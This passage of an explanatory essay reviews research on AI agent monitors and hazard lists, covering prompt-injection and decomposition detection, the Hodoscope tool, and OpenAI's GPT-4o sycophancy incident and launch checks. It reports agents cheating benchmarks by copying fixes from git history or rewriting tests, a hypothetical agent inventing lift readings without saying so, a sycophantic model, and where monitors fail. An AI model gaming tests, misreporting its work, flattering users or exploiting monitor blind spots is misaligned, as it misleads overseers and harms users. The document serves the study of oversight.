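Pramod and colleagues tested monitors with much shorter prompts and no hazard list. They built about 6,200 transcripts, most written by an AI model, covering two threats. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts an instruction into something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows it as though the user had given it. In a decomposition attack, the user breaks a harmful request into parts that each look harmless.

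Two of the monitors read the whole conversation so far but have different instructions. The one with the content-framed prompt is told to judge how malicious "the overall intention of these tasks" is. The one with the action-framed prompt is told to judge how malicious the assistant's current action is, and to use what users and tools have written only as context. Another action-framed monitor uses one model call to quote the relevant passages and another to score them.

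The table gives AUC (the AUROC measure from earlier, here on a scale from 0 to 1) and recall at a false-alarm rate of at most 10%.

| Monitor | AUC, decomposition | AUC, injection | Recall, decomposition | Recall, injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content-framed | 0.96 | 0.52 | 96% | Could not meet the limit |
| Action-framed | 0.95 | 0.99 | 94% | 99.7% |
| Action-framed, two steps | 0.95 | 0.99 | 93% | 99.5% |

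The content-framed monitor scored 0.52 because it detected the injected instructions but could not separate agents that obeyed them from agents that refused. The harmless transcripts in this test also contained an injected instruction, which the agent refused before finishing the user's task. The monitor gave 63% of these transcripts the highest possible score.

The two prompts also differed in scoring, since the content-framed monitor gave a score after every message, including the one that delivered the attack, while the action-framed monitor scored only the agent's messages. The change of question is still the most likely reason for most of the gap, because the content-framed question gave no reason for a lower score when the agent refused.

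These results are good evidence for general instructions. A single question about the agent's actions worked for both threats, although neither prompt mentions injection, decomposition or any category of harm. By comparison, Llama Guard 4 scored 0.91 on decomposition and 0.80 on injection. The injection score is much better than guessing, even though Llama Guard 4 has no category for an agent that obeys a stranger's instruction.

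However, the general question asks about malice, so it can miss harm done without it. The lift agent fills a gap to finish its report, with no malicious purpose, and a monitor could fairly rate that as merely careless. "How much harm could this action cause?" would include the lift report, but probably also many ordinary mistakes. Pramod and colleagues did not test this wording.

A false-alarm limit of 10% is also too high for everyday monitoring, where harmful runs are rare. The action-framed monitors judged more than actions. In a further test, the agent refused at the first harmful step of a decomposition attack, but the monitors still flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts on most of the models tested.

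The monitors' timing was also poor. The researchers checked whether the first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attack. For decomposition attacks, the action-framed monitors' first flag fell in that window in only 33% to 50% of cases, mostly because they flagged too early. A reviewer who opens an early flag may find only preparation and dismiss it.

### Why a specification is never known to be complete

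Pramod and colleagues also argue that a monitor can't check a transcript against the set of all harmful or disallowed intents, so a company writes a safety specification, which is a list or set of rules that stands in for that set. They conclude that the specification is always incomplete because nobody can know the full set in advance, and that a benchmark probably overestimates safety because real attackers can be more inventive than its designers.

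If nobody can know H, it follows only that nobody can confirm that a list covers it. A list could still be complete, and somebody might manage to write one for a program that can only switch a lamp on and off. For an agent with a command line and a browser, the possible harms depend on every system the agent can reach, so it is hard to avoid the stronger conclusion that no list covers H.

The argument applies most strongly to specific rules. A broader rule, such as one against anything irreversible, can cover harms its writer never imagined, but the monitor has to interpret it and can do so wrongly. For example, a monitor might treat a false lift inspection report as reversible because the company can correct it at any time, and overlook that an injury caused by the skipped inspection can't be undone.

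The point about inventive attackers is also narrower than it needs to be, since the lift company's list has a gap even though nobody attacked the company. A benchmark written by the same people would have the same gap.

### Where the test cases come from

Published recall figures for agent monitors are often high. In the *Risk Report*, Anthropic gives four for its supervising model:

- 91% of 187 synthetic runs based on subtle attack scenarios
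- 100% of 37 simple attack runs from the UK's AI Security Institute
- 98% of 46 attack runs from another group of researchers
- all 5 of a set of real runs that staff had edited by hand to include an attack

The five edited runs follow pathways from the company's 2025 report, so they came directly from the list of feared harms. The other cases also began with an attack someone had designed. The figures are good evidence that the monitor catches anticipated attacks like these but, as with any test built from a list, they provide almost no evidence about unlisted harms.

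GovAI raises a different problem with the same figures. Anthropic reports how often the monitor flags an attack, but not how often the flagged attack passes the later filters and reaches a person. As of February, the company had not tested the model that removes common false alarms. That model could well filter out an unlisted harm if it resembles something reviewers usually dismiss.

OpenAI compares its monitor's flags with those of employees, and reports that the monitor caught every transcript that employees had flagged independently. GovAI objects that this result means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. That is a fair criticism of the figure, but employee reports have an advantage over synthetic attacks. They don't start from a list, so an employee may report a problem that no category describes.

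The 52 real overeager actions in Anthropic's test of auto mode have the same advantage. They come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or the company flagged it later. Collecting such cases is slow, and they are limited to harms that somebody noticed. METR also found few natural examples of misbehaviour for its own test transcripts, and those varied little. The examples it produced by prompting agents were often obvious.

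Researchers who want a large test therefore have to create the cases themselves. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) made 1,505 examples of misbehaviour and paired each with a harmless response. They began with three categories: safety and permission violations, sycophancy and bias, and specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole in its task. For safety and permission violations, they reused existing collections of harmful answers and insecure code. For sycophancy, they added a misleading hint to a question and kept the case only if the model answered correctly without the hint and wrongly with it.

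Examples of specification gaming were the hardest to collect. Yang and colleagues wrote tasks with deliberate loopholes and kept a response only if two experts agreed that the model had exploited one. They also required a clearly harmless response to the same task. These steps make the labels trustworthy but exclude doubtful cases, and a new kind of harm is likely to look doubtful at first. Yang and colleagues note that the loopholes a model may find are difficult to anticipate.

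Even on these selected cases, the 22 models tested as monitors missed from under 10% to about 70% of the misbehaviour. Asking a monitor to quote evidence for its verdict made it miss fewer safety violations but raise more false alarms. It helped little with sycophancy, which may be spread through the whole answer. An omission, such as a report's failure to mention nine missing days, would be even harder to quote.

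Yang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to test whether learning from known kinds of misbehaviour helps it detect other kinds. After training on safety violations in code, its miss rate on such violations fell from 59% to 0%, with a false-alarm rate of 3%. But it missed 86% of specification gaming in code, a failure that a company would not discover by testing the model only on safety violations. Training on the full collection of 153,581 examples raised the miss rate on specification gaming from 49% before any training to 70%. Similarly, in the clothing experiment, training a detector on labelled shirts made it worse at finding boots.

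Training on examples of sycophancy did carry over to other kinds of misbehaviour. The version trained this way caught most misbehaviour in almost every category, but it also wrongly flagged 64% to 93% of harmless responses.

Keeping test cases secret solves only part of the problem. After Anthropic improved auto mode using attacks that Apollo had shared, Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never received. The monitor caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic reasonably concludes that the improvement extended beyond the examples it had seen, but new examples of a familiar harm are much easier to catch than a new kind of harm.

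## Searching agent transcripts without a list

An AI model can overlook a harm even when asked an open question without a hazard list. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which coding agents fix known faults in real programs. Each program comes with its git history, a record of changes to the code. In one evaluation, an outdated set-up left later changes in that history, including the official fix. An agent ran "git log", which displays the history, and retrieved the fix instead of working it out.

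The researchers showed this command to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked it to look for suspicious or problematic behaviour. The model described the command as "a routine investigation step". When the researchers told it that some agents use git log to retrieve the official fix, it immediately identified the problem.

Shin's models did much better with an open question, reporting almost every life-threatening finding. But a collapsed lung is dangerous in any patient, while reading a program's history is normal work for a programmer and becomes cheating only when the history contains the answer to a test. An open-ended instruction doesn't give the monitor that kind of context.

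The test used one command from one run, so it can't show how often this happens. If Opus 4.6 was given only the command, and not what the agent did with the result, a good human reviewer might have let it pass too. The researchers don't describe a comparison with an innocent use of git log, which the model might also have flagged once it had information about the exploit.

Zhong and colleagues conclude only that nobody can assume AI judges will catch kinds of misbehaviour they haven't been primed to recognise. They also report in *hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision* that AI monitors frequently accepted agents' sophisticated justifications for cheating, possibly because agents and monitors have similar training. They therefore built Hodoscope, a tool that helps a person decide what to read and leaves the final judgement to that person.

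### Comparing groups of agents

Hodoscope relies on the idea that misbehaviour is rarely spread evenly. A strong model may cheat in ways that a weaker one doesn't, and a model may cheat on one benchmark because only that benchmark has a loophole. The tool therefore looks for actions that one group of runs contains more often than the others. The groups can be different models on the same tasks, or one model on different tasks. The process has five steps:

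1. The program splits every transcript into single actions, each consisting of a tool call and its result.
2. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, one on what the agent did and one on its probable reason.
3. Another model converts each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
4. A standard method called t-SNE uses these numbers to place every action on a flat map, with similar actions close together.
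5. The program estimates how densely each group's actions fill each part of the map, and subtracts the average density of the other groups.

The summaries leave out file and program names, because otherwise the map would mostly sort actions by project instead of by what the agent was doing. When an agent displays part of a file, for example, the first line of the summary should be something like "Read a range of lines from a source file".

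For a group g and a point p on the map, the density difference is:

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − [1 / (K − 1)] × (the sum of f_h(p) over every other group h)

Here f_g(p) is the density of group g's actions at that point, and K is the number of groups. Suppose three models have densities of 0.30, 0.02 and 0.04 in the part of the map where agents read git history. The difference for the first model is 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27, and the map shows that area in red. The difference is zero where all three models have a density of 0.20, perhaps because they all read source files.

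A reviewer can click on points in the red areas to read the original actions, or have the program put a group's actions in order. The program starts with the most distinctive action, then favours those that are both distinctive and far from the ones already chosen, so that the reviewer doesn't keep reading examples of the same trick.

Comparing groups can reveal misbehaviour that ordinary anomaly detection might miss. If an agent cheats constantly, cheating can look normal within its own group, but it still stands out next to agents that don't cheat.

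### An unknown flaw in Commit0

Zhong and colleagues made their main discovery with the tool in Commit0, a benchmark that removes most of the code from a real program and asks an agent to rewrite it. They compared 15 models and saw that one cluster of git commands was unusually common for MiniMax-M2.5, from the Chinese company MiniMax. When they read some of these actions, they found that the agent was looking through the git history for the original code and copying it. The benchmark's designers had removed the code from the current version of each program but left it in the history.

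The transcripts came from OpenHands, which makes open-source coding agents and publishes test results for many models. *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* (Neubig, 2026) describes the fix, which was to give agents a copy of each program without its earlier history. OpenHands then ran the tests again.

| Model | Score before | Score after | Runtime before | Runtime after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
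| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

The evidence is strongest for MiniMax-M2.5. In the original transcripts, 163 of its 940 actions exploited the git history. Once it could no longer copy, it lost more than half of its score and took almost four times as long.

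The case against the other four models is weaker. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the benchmark had 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 went from eight solved tasks to three, while each of the others solved only two fewer. A model's score can change by that much between runs. DeepSeek's model also became faster after the fix, though losing a shortcut would be expected to slow it down. But all four scores fell, and chance alone would probably have raised some of them.

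Zhong and colleagues also used Hodoscope to look for two known exploits. One was the git-history exploit on SWE-bench, which they found by comparing iQuest-Coder-V1, the model involved, with four others. Only 79 of iQuest-Coder-V1's 4,006 actions used git log, but they formed a visible cluster.

The other search used ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. The researchers compared GPT-5's actions on these tasks with its actions on the original, solvable versions. The map showed separate clusters for different ways of cheating, such as rewriting the tests or adding code that handles one test as a special case.

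Each of the three searches took less than ten minutes of human reading and no more than 12 actions. Zhong and colleagues describe the two rediscoveries as blind, but both exploits were public by then, and Zhong and Raghunathan had helped create ImpossibleBench. They would have known what those cheats looked like. Commit0 is better evidence because nobody had reported its flaw.

### How much reading it saves

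To measure the effort more carefully, the researchers counted how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first clear case of misbehaviour. They repeated the count ten times for each benchmark, using a random half of the actions each time. The table compares the full method with versions that each lack one part, and with reading actions in random order.

| Benchmark | Share of actions that were misbehaviour | Full method | Without comparing groups | Without summaries | Random order |
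|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 17.3% | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 4 | 62 | 8 | 91 |
| SWE-bench (iQuest) | 3.3% | 3 | 4 | 31 | 29 |

The full method reached misbehaviour within about four actions on every benchmark, while reading in random order took 6 to 23 times as many. Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two benchmarks, the misbehaviour formed such a dense cluster that starting with an agent's most common kinds of action worked almost as well.

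An older method, which ranks actions by how poorly they fit the clusters of the other groups, needed 4, 20 and 87 actions, even though the researchers used the correct answers to pick its best setting for each benchmark. Replacing Hodoscope's language models with cheaper ones from 2024 made little difference, so the tool doesn't seem to need a summariser as capable as the agents it examines.

These figures are probably optimistic for a real search. The reviewer was a program that matched patterns, such as an edit to a test file, and it never misclassified a cheat as routine work. A person who sees git log without knowing about the loophole could take it for routine work, as Opus 4.6 did. The count also covers only the group known to contain the misbehaviour. Somebody who didn't know which of the 15 Commit0 models to suspect might have to read a few actions from each.

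The misbehaviour was also fairly common in ImpossibleBench, at 1.1% of actions. If a share p of actions is harmful, a reviewer reading in random order must read about 1/p actions on average to find a harmful one. That is about 91 actions for ImpossibleBench, but 100,000 if only one action in 100,000 is harmful. A 23-fold saving would still leave more than 4,000 actions to read, and the saving might be smaller for such a rare harm.

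Processing 11,855 actions for the SWE-bench search cost about $35 in computing, so a million actions of similar length would cost roughly $3,000.

### Adding the discoveries to a monitor's prompt

Once someone identifies a new kind of misbehaviour, the obvious next step is to tell the automated monitors about it. Zhong and colleagues tested this with four OpenAI models that read whole transcripts from ImpossibleBench and scored how likely the agent was to have cheated.

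The original prompt was a nearly open-ended instruction for the monitor to use its own judgement about what counts as cheating. It named only one forbidden act, changing the tests. The second version added six real examples from Hodoscope's clusters, with comments explaining why each was cheating. In two, an agent rewrote a test, and in the other four, agents added special-purpose code to pass a test. This version stated more than once that the examples were not exhaustive.

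The table gives AUC and recall at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Monitor | AUC, original prompt | AUC, with examples | Recall, original prompt | Recall, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.619 | 0.684 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 0.907 | 70.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.967 | 0.926 | 86.0% | 58.0% |

The examples helped the two weaker monitors, though GPT-4o mini remained useless at this false-alarm rate. But GPT-5.4-mini, which had been the best of the four, lost 28 points of recall. Adding the same examples to a good monitor could therefore make it worse at catching the kind of cheating they illustrate.

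Zhong and colleagues suggest that strong models already recognise these patterns, and that the examples may make them focus on particular tricks instead of reasoning more broadly. This would be a form of the narrowing that Shin found with narrow tasks. The hypothesis is reasonable, but they did not test it. If it is right, the cheats that GPT-5.4-mini missed should mostly be unlike the six examples, which the researchers could check by sorting the missed cases by type.

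Another possibility is that the examples made honest work look suspicious. Programmers often add flags and special cases for good reasons, but one comment in the prompt calls specialised behaviour in tests "a clear red flag". If more than 5% of honest runs received very high scores, the team would have to raise its threshold to stay within the false-alarm limit, and would miss many cheating runs it had caught before. This would also fit the relatively small fall in AUC, because a few honest runs with very high scores reduce recall at a strict limit much more than they reduce AUC. The remedy would also be different, because examples of honest code that resembles cheating might reduce false alarms but wouldn't stop a monitor from focusing too narrowly on six tricks.

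The experiment also doesn't establish that examples harm strong monitors in general. GPT-5.4-mini was the only one of the four monitors set to reason at length, so its result may reflect that setting rather than its strength. The researchers chose the six examples by hand in under ten minutes and did not try other examples or a different number of them. As with the anomaly detectors, a team could test the monitor before and after adding an example, or keep the old version running alongside the new one.

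### Harms that a comparison misses

Hodoscope works best with at least two groups to compare. The comparison can't reveal a harmful action that every group takes equally often, because the density difference is zero. A cheat that all current models have learned would therefore look like normal behaviour. Hodoscope may also miss very rare harms, because an action that occurs in a single run may not form a visible cluster.

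At the lift company, the agent invented readings for one lift in one month. If the company compared this agent with an older model, a handful of unusual actions could easily go unnoticed among thousands. It would do better to collect reports from many buildings and compare the months that have missing readings with the months that don't. Actions that fill gaps with an average should then stand out. But to choose that comparison, somebody would have to suspect that missing readings matter. That is still a guess about where harm might occur, though a much looser one than writing a hazard list requires.

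The map also shows only what the agent did. It could include the step in which the agent calculated an average, but not its failure to mention this in the report. And a summary such as "fill in missing values, for completing a report" would sound harmless to a reviewer who didn't know that engineers use these readings to decide which lifts to inspect.

Zhong and colleagues stress that an unusual action is not necessarily bad, since one model may simply tend to debug differently from another. They designed the tool to let people judge which actions are misbehaviour, because the answer varies between settings. The tool therefore produces candidates for review and has no recall or false-alarm rate of its own to compare with those of other monitors.

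Researchers can try to provoke harms that are too rare to appear in ordinary transcripts. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* by making small changes to harmless instructions until an agent did something unsafe.

Other evidence may not be in the transcript. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes a system that runs an agent in isolation and records what its programs do on the computer, including their network traffic. It then compares runs by the commands, files and hosts involved. Among runs that passed all their tests, 7% had read the files used for grading and 18% included activity unrelated to the task.

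### Letting a model name the problem

Another way to search without a list is to have a language model describe whatever looks wrong in its own words. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) tried this on systems in which several agents work together. Its monitor first flags unusual runs with anomaly detection. A language model then normally assigns each flagged run to a category from a fixed list, such as bias or prompt injection, or calls it "benign".

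In one variant, Solomon and colleagues removed the fixed list and let the model write its own labels. They read the labels and found them relevant but inconsistent. Similar cases of bias appeared under both "Inconsistent Context Interpretation" and "Contextual Ambiguity Anomaly". A company tracking whether a new problem was spreading would have trouble counting it under two names. Drug regulators avoid this by coding reports with a shared medical dictionary. The researchers suggest grouping similar labels afterwards. They had no correct answers to score the free-text labels against, so the gain in coverage is unknown.

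The fixed list helped the model dismiss many false alarms. In a test where the user's request contained false information, checking flags against the list reduced the false-alarm rate from 27% to 7%, but it also reduced recall from 90% to 75%. The additional missed cases were of a kind the list covered. An unlisted harm could be even easier to dismiss as benign, though the researchers did not test this.

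The first stage handled new tools poorly. When Solomon and colleagues gave a trip-planning system a new tool for checking the weather, the false-alarm rate rose from 25% to 89%, because the monitor had not been trained on normal runs with that tool. Rewording one agent's instructions raised it only to 27%. A company that often gives its agents new tools would have to retrain such a monitor each time.

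Many tools for searching large collections of transcripts need a named target. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which a user names an undesirable behaviour, such as claiming that tests passed without running them. A program scans the transcripts for signs of it, and a language model checks the matches. The researchers used 252,557 sessions from real use of two agent systems, far too many for a person to read.

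Their results show why lists are attractive at that scale. They compared methods on three known behaviours, allowing each method 10 million tokens of language-model reading. The targeted search found an average of 57 sessions with the behaviour, while a model that read sessions directly found about 17. Min and colleagues limit the tool to behaviours with signs that a program can search for, because having a model or a person inspect every session would cost too much.

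The researchers set aside 20,000 sessions and, rather than start with a list, had a language model report anything that looked undesirable, with evidence. A stronger model grouped similar findings, and people then chose which groups to turn into searchable behaviours. The final catalogue has 28 behaviours, including repeating a failed action unchanged and using commands that don't exist.

*Insights Generator*, by Manglik, Chatrath and Xue, also looks for patterns across many runs, since a single transcript can't show what an agent does systematically. This favours problems that recur. TraceDance likewise kept only recurring behaviours that a program could locate, and this filter would have removed a rare harm even if the first model had reported it.

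## The GPT-4o update and OpenAI's launch checks

Companies also test models for harms before release, and these tests work much like a hazard list. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter users or agree with them even when they were wrong or when agreement could hurt them.

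OpenAI published two explanations of the incident. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, called the model "overly flattering or agreeable". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which followed three days later, gave a broader description that also covered validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The broader description matters for testing because a test for unearned praise would miss a chatbot that fuels a user's anger.

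### What changed in training

OpenAI trains each update partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can also favour agreeable answers.

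Changes that seem harmless separately can cause a problem together. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer three points above a flattering one, and each of two changes favours the flattering answer by two points. Either change alone leaves the frank answer one point ahead, but both together put the flattering answer ahead by one. Tests of the separate changes would not reveal this. OpenAI also evaluated the combined model, so it could have caught the problem if one of those tests had measured sycophancy.

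### What the launch checks measured

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No problem reported |
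| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of users | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch. The company also had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release. It had no launch test for sycophancy.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and the update had just trained the model to earn better ratings. If users rate flattery highly, a sycophantic model should do well on this test.

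OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Users soon complained that the model flattered them. One wrote in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, that it called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a more dangerous case, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and it wrote them.

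By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

The complaints may be consistent with the A/B result. Average ratings can hide a small number of harmful conversations, and people may enjoy one flattering answer but lose patience after a week of them. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Users can also describe a problem in their own words when they complain, which they can't do with a thumbs-down.

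### What the testers noticed

OpenAI knew about the risk of sycophancy but had not included it in the list of harms that governed releases. Its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while, and its Model Spec, the company's written description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Researchers there were also studying the related problems of mirroring and emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

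According to OpenAI, hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. They seem to have noticed a symptom without naming the problem, so it is less accurate to say that they noticed sycophancy and managers ignored them. A question about sycophancy on their form might have helped, as the tick-list helped radiologists find the breast mass, but we can't tell from the accounts whether it would have.

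OpenAI says it considered whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", but launched because users had responded well. Willison (2025), a software developer who had found OpenAI's first account thin, welcomed the detail in the second. Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

That reading fits the text best. The testers' warning reached the people who made the decision, but it was vague, and no test could confirm it. Of the ways an unlisted harm can be missed, this is closest to a form with no field for it. In this case, though, the testers mentioned the problem anyway, and the decision-makers gave more weight to the good scores.

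The decision looks worse in hindsight than it may have looked then. OpenAI does not report how many testers had doubts, or how often they had said similar things about updates that turned out well. Suppose one update in ten has a serious problem, and testers say something feels off about 80% of the bad updates and 30% of the good ones. Over 100 updates, they would raise doubts about 8 bad ones and 27 good ones. A company that blocked every update they doubted would delay more than three good ones for each bad one it stopped.

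Without blocking the update, OpenAI could have asked the testers to collect the answers that bothered them and checked whether those answers had something in common. An engineer's comment that the lift company's reports look "too smooth" is a similar warning. It doesn't prove that the agent invented readings, but it is a good reason to compare a few reports with the sensor data.

### New tests after the incident

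OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. The company committed to blocking launches on the basis of qualitative signals or approximate measurements, even when A/B tests look good. It did not specify how many testers must object, or how strongly, to stop a launch. OpenAI planned to release some updates first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.

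OpenAI made its next additions five months later, in October 2025. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future releases. In the meantime, OpenAI had made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT. *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that OpenAI was still working on better benchmarks for emotional distress when GPT-5 launched.

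Once the new tests existed, OpenAI ran them on the August model and an October update designed to handle distress better. The table shows the share of answers that AI graders judged to comply with OpenAI's policies, with three other categories for comparison.

| Category | August model | October model |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance (new test) | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health (new test) | 27.3% | 92.6% |
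| Self-harm, stated intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Threatening harassment | 65.3% | 70.6% |
| Extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% |

These results support adding entries to a hazard list. The August model had serious weaknesses in two areas that OpenAI could not yet measure well, and the updated model did far better in both. But OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use, and the categories may differ in difficulty. The test gains may also overstate the improvement elsewhere, since failures fell by 95% on emotional reliance and 90% on mental health, while OpenAI estimated a general reduction of 65% to 80% in responses that fell short of what it wanted.

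The delay shows the limits of adding entries one at a time. In May, OpenAI had said that its researchers studied emotional reliance but its launch process did not cover it. OpenAI first added the harm that had just caused an incident to its launch checks, and released a major new model before it had a standard test for emotional reliance. It may have had good reasons, since the October work involved more than 170 mental health experts and a poor test can be misleading. OpenAI was also working on the problem in other ways. Its *Helping people when they need it most* reports that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance.

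Monitoring can also miss a newly listed harm if the test for it examines the wrong evidence. A test that scores single answers, for example, may not show how a user comes to depend on a chatbot over several weeks. OpenAI's August post listed safeguards in long conversations among the things it still needed to improve. In 2026, OpenAI described work on recognising risks that become clear only over time, but limited it to self-harm and harm to others.

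Adding an entry after each incident therefore fixes a real gap but leaves the company exposed to the next unlisted harm, as happens when legislators amend a reporting law after an accident. Of the remedies, only the volunteer testing and the greater weight for informal judgement could catch an unlisted harm, because neither requires anyone to name the harm in advance.

### Unknown risks in the Preparedness Framework

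OpenAI already had a formal process for finding missing categories, but only for much larger harms. Its Preparedness Framework is a policy on catastrophic risks, such as the death of many people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) listed four tracked categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI tested for each one and rated it from low to critical. The framework described this list as "almost certainly not exhaustive".

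The framework therefore gave a Preparedness team the job of watching for "unknown unknowns" and arguing for new categories in its reports. An advisory group would assess each case, and OpenAI's leaders would decide. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* describes one part of this work, a public challenge that awarded $25,000 in credits to each of the ten best submissions on less obvious but plausible risks.

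The 2023 framework also included a sample scorecard with a row for unknown unknowns, rated "low". OpenAI stressed that all the ratings were invented for illustration, but the sample listed possible tests for each of the four named categories and none for unknown unknowns. It is hard to see what evidence could justify a "low" rating there, since testers who find nothing may have looked in the wrong places. The fault-tree experiments suggest that people may give such a row too little weight.

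OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced that version on 15 April, ten days before the GPT-4o update reached all users. The new version has neither the scorecard row nor a separate process for unknown unknowns, and their removal isn't in its list of key changes. OpenAI instead chooses categories through a "holistic risk assessment" and reviews them periodically or when it learns something significant.

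The table compares the two versions with OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules.

| Risk | 2023 framework | 2025 framework | 2026 governance document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tracked | Three risk tiers |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked | Three risk tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research category | Included, with threat models still in development |
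| AI self-improvement | Part of model autonomy | Tracked | Part of loss of control |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Tracked | Removed | Included, but with no defined tiers |
| Unknown unknowns | Separate process | No separate process | No separate process |

The 2025 version tracks a category only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm that nobody has thought of fails the first two criteria, because "plausible" means that somebody can identify how the harm would come about, and "measurable" means that somebody can build a test for it. That version does add research categories for dangers that OpenAI can name but not yet test properly, such as a model that deliberately underperforms on evaluations.

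OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it did not fit the definition of severe harm and, in the company's view, often needed society-wide solutions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, objects that persuasion did not even become a research category. The governance document brings persuasion back as "harmful manipulation", but calls the approach "exploratory" and relies mainly on monitoring after release.

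This removal isn't to blame for the sycophancy incident. The sample persuasion tests in the 2023 version measured whether a model could change people's beliefs or get them to act, whereas a sycophantic model mostly reinforces what they already think. Sycophancy also harms people gradually, and the April update was far below the framework's severity threshold. Even the framework's search for unknown unknowns covered only catastrophic risks, so both it and the ordinary launch tests could miss a harm that was unfamiliar but not catastrophic.

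Some harms may be impossible to anticipate before release. In the talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, the company's then head of preparedness argued that people thinking in a room would never come up with some unknown unknowns, and that OpenAI learns about them by releasing models carefully and watching how people use them. This worked for sycophancy in that users exposed the problem within days and OpenAI could restore the old model. But it is a poor way to discover a catastrophic harm, which may be impossible to undo.

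OpenAI has since said that it will change the framework again. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. The new monitoring covers more runs and uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. It again relies on a list of known dangers: unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

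In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 framework as the basis for its decisions. It is also less clear who now looks for missing categories. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July, but the company says the team remains.

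## Legal lists of reportable events

A company can add a harm to its launch checks whenever it chooses, but legislators have to amend the law to add one to a legal hazard list. Until they do, nobody has a legal duty to report the unlisted harm. Governments faced this problem with infectious diseases long before they wrote rules for AI, and they replaced most of their list with a set of questions.

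### From three diseases to four questions

The International Health Regulations are a binding agreement on which health events countries must report to the World Health Organization (WHO). The 1969 version relied on a list of diseases, and by the 1980s only cholera, plague and yellow fever remained. When SARS, a new lung infection, spread from country to country in 2003, the Regulations did not require any government to report it.

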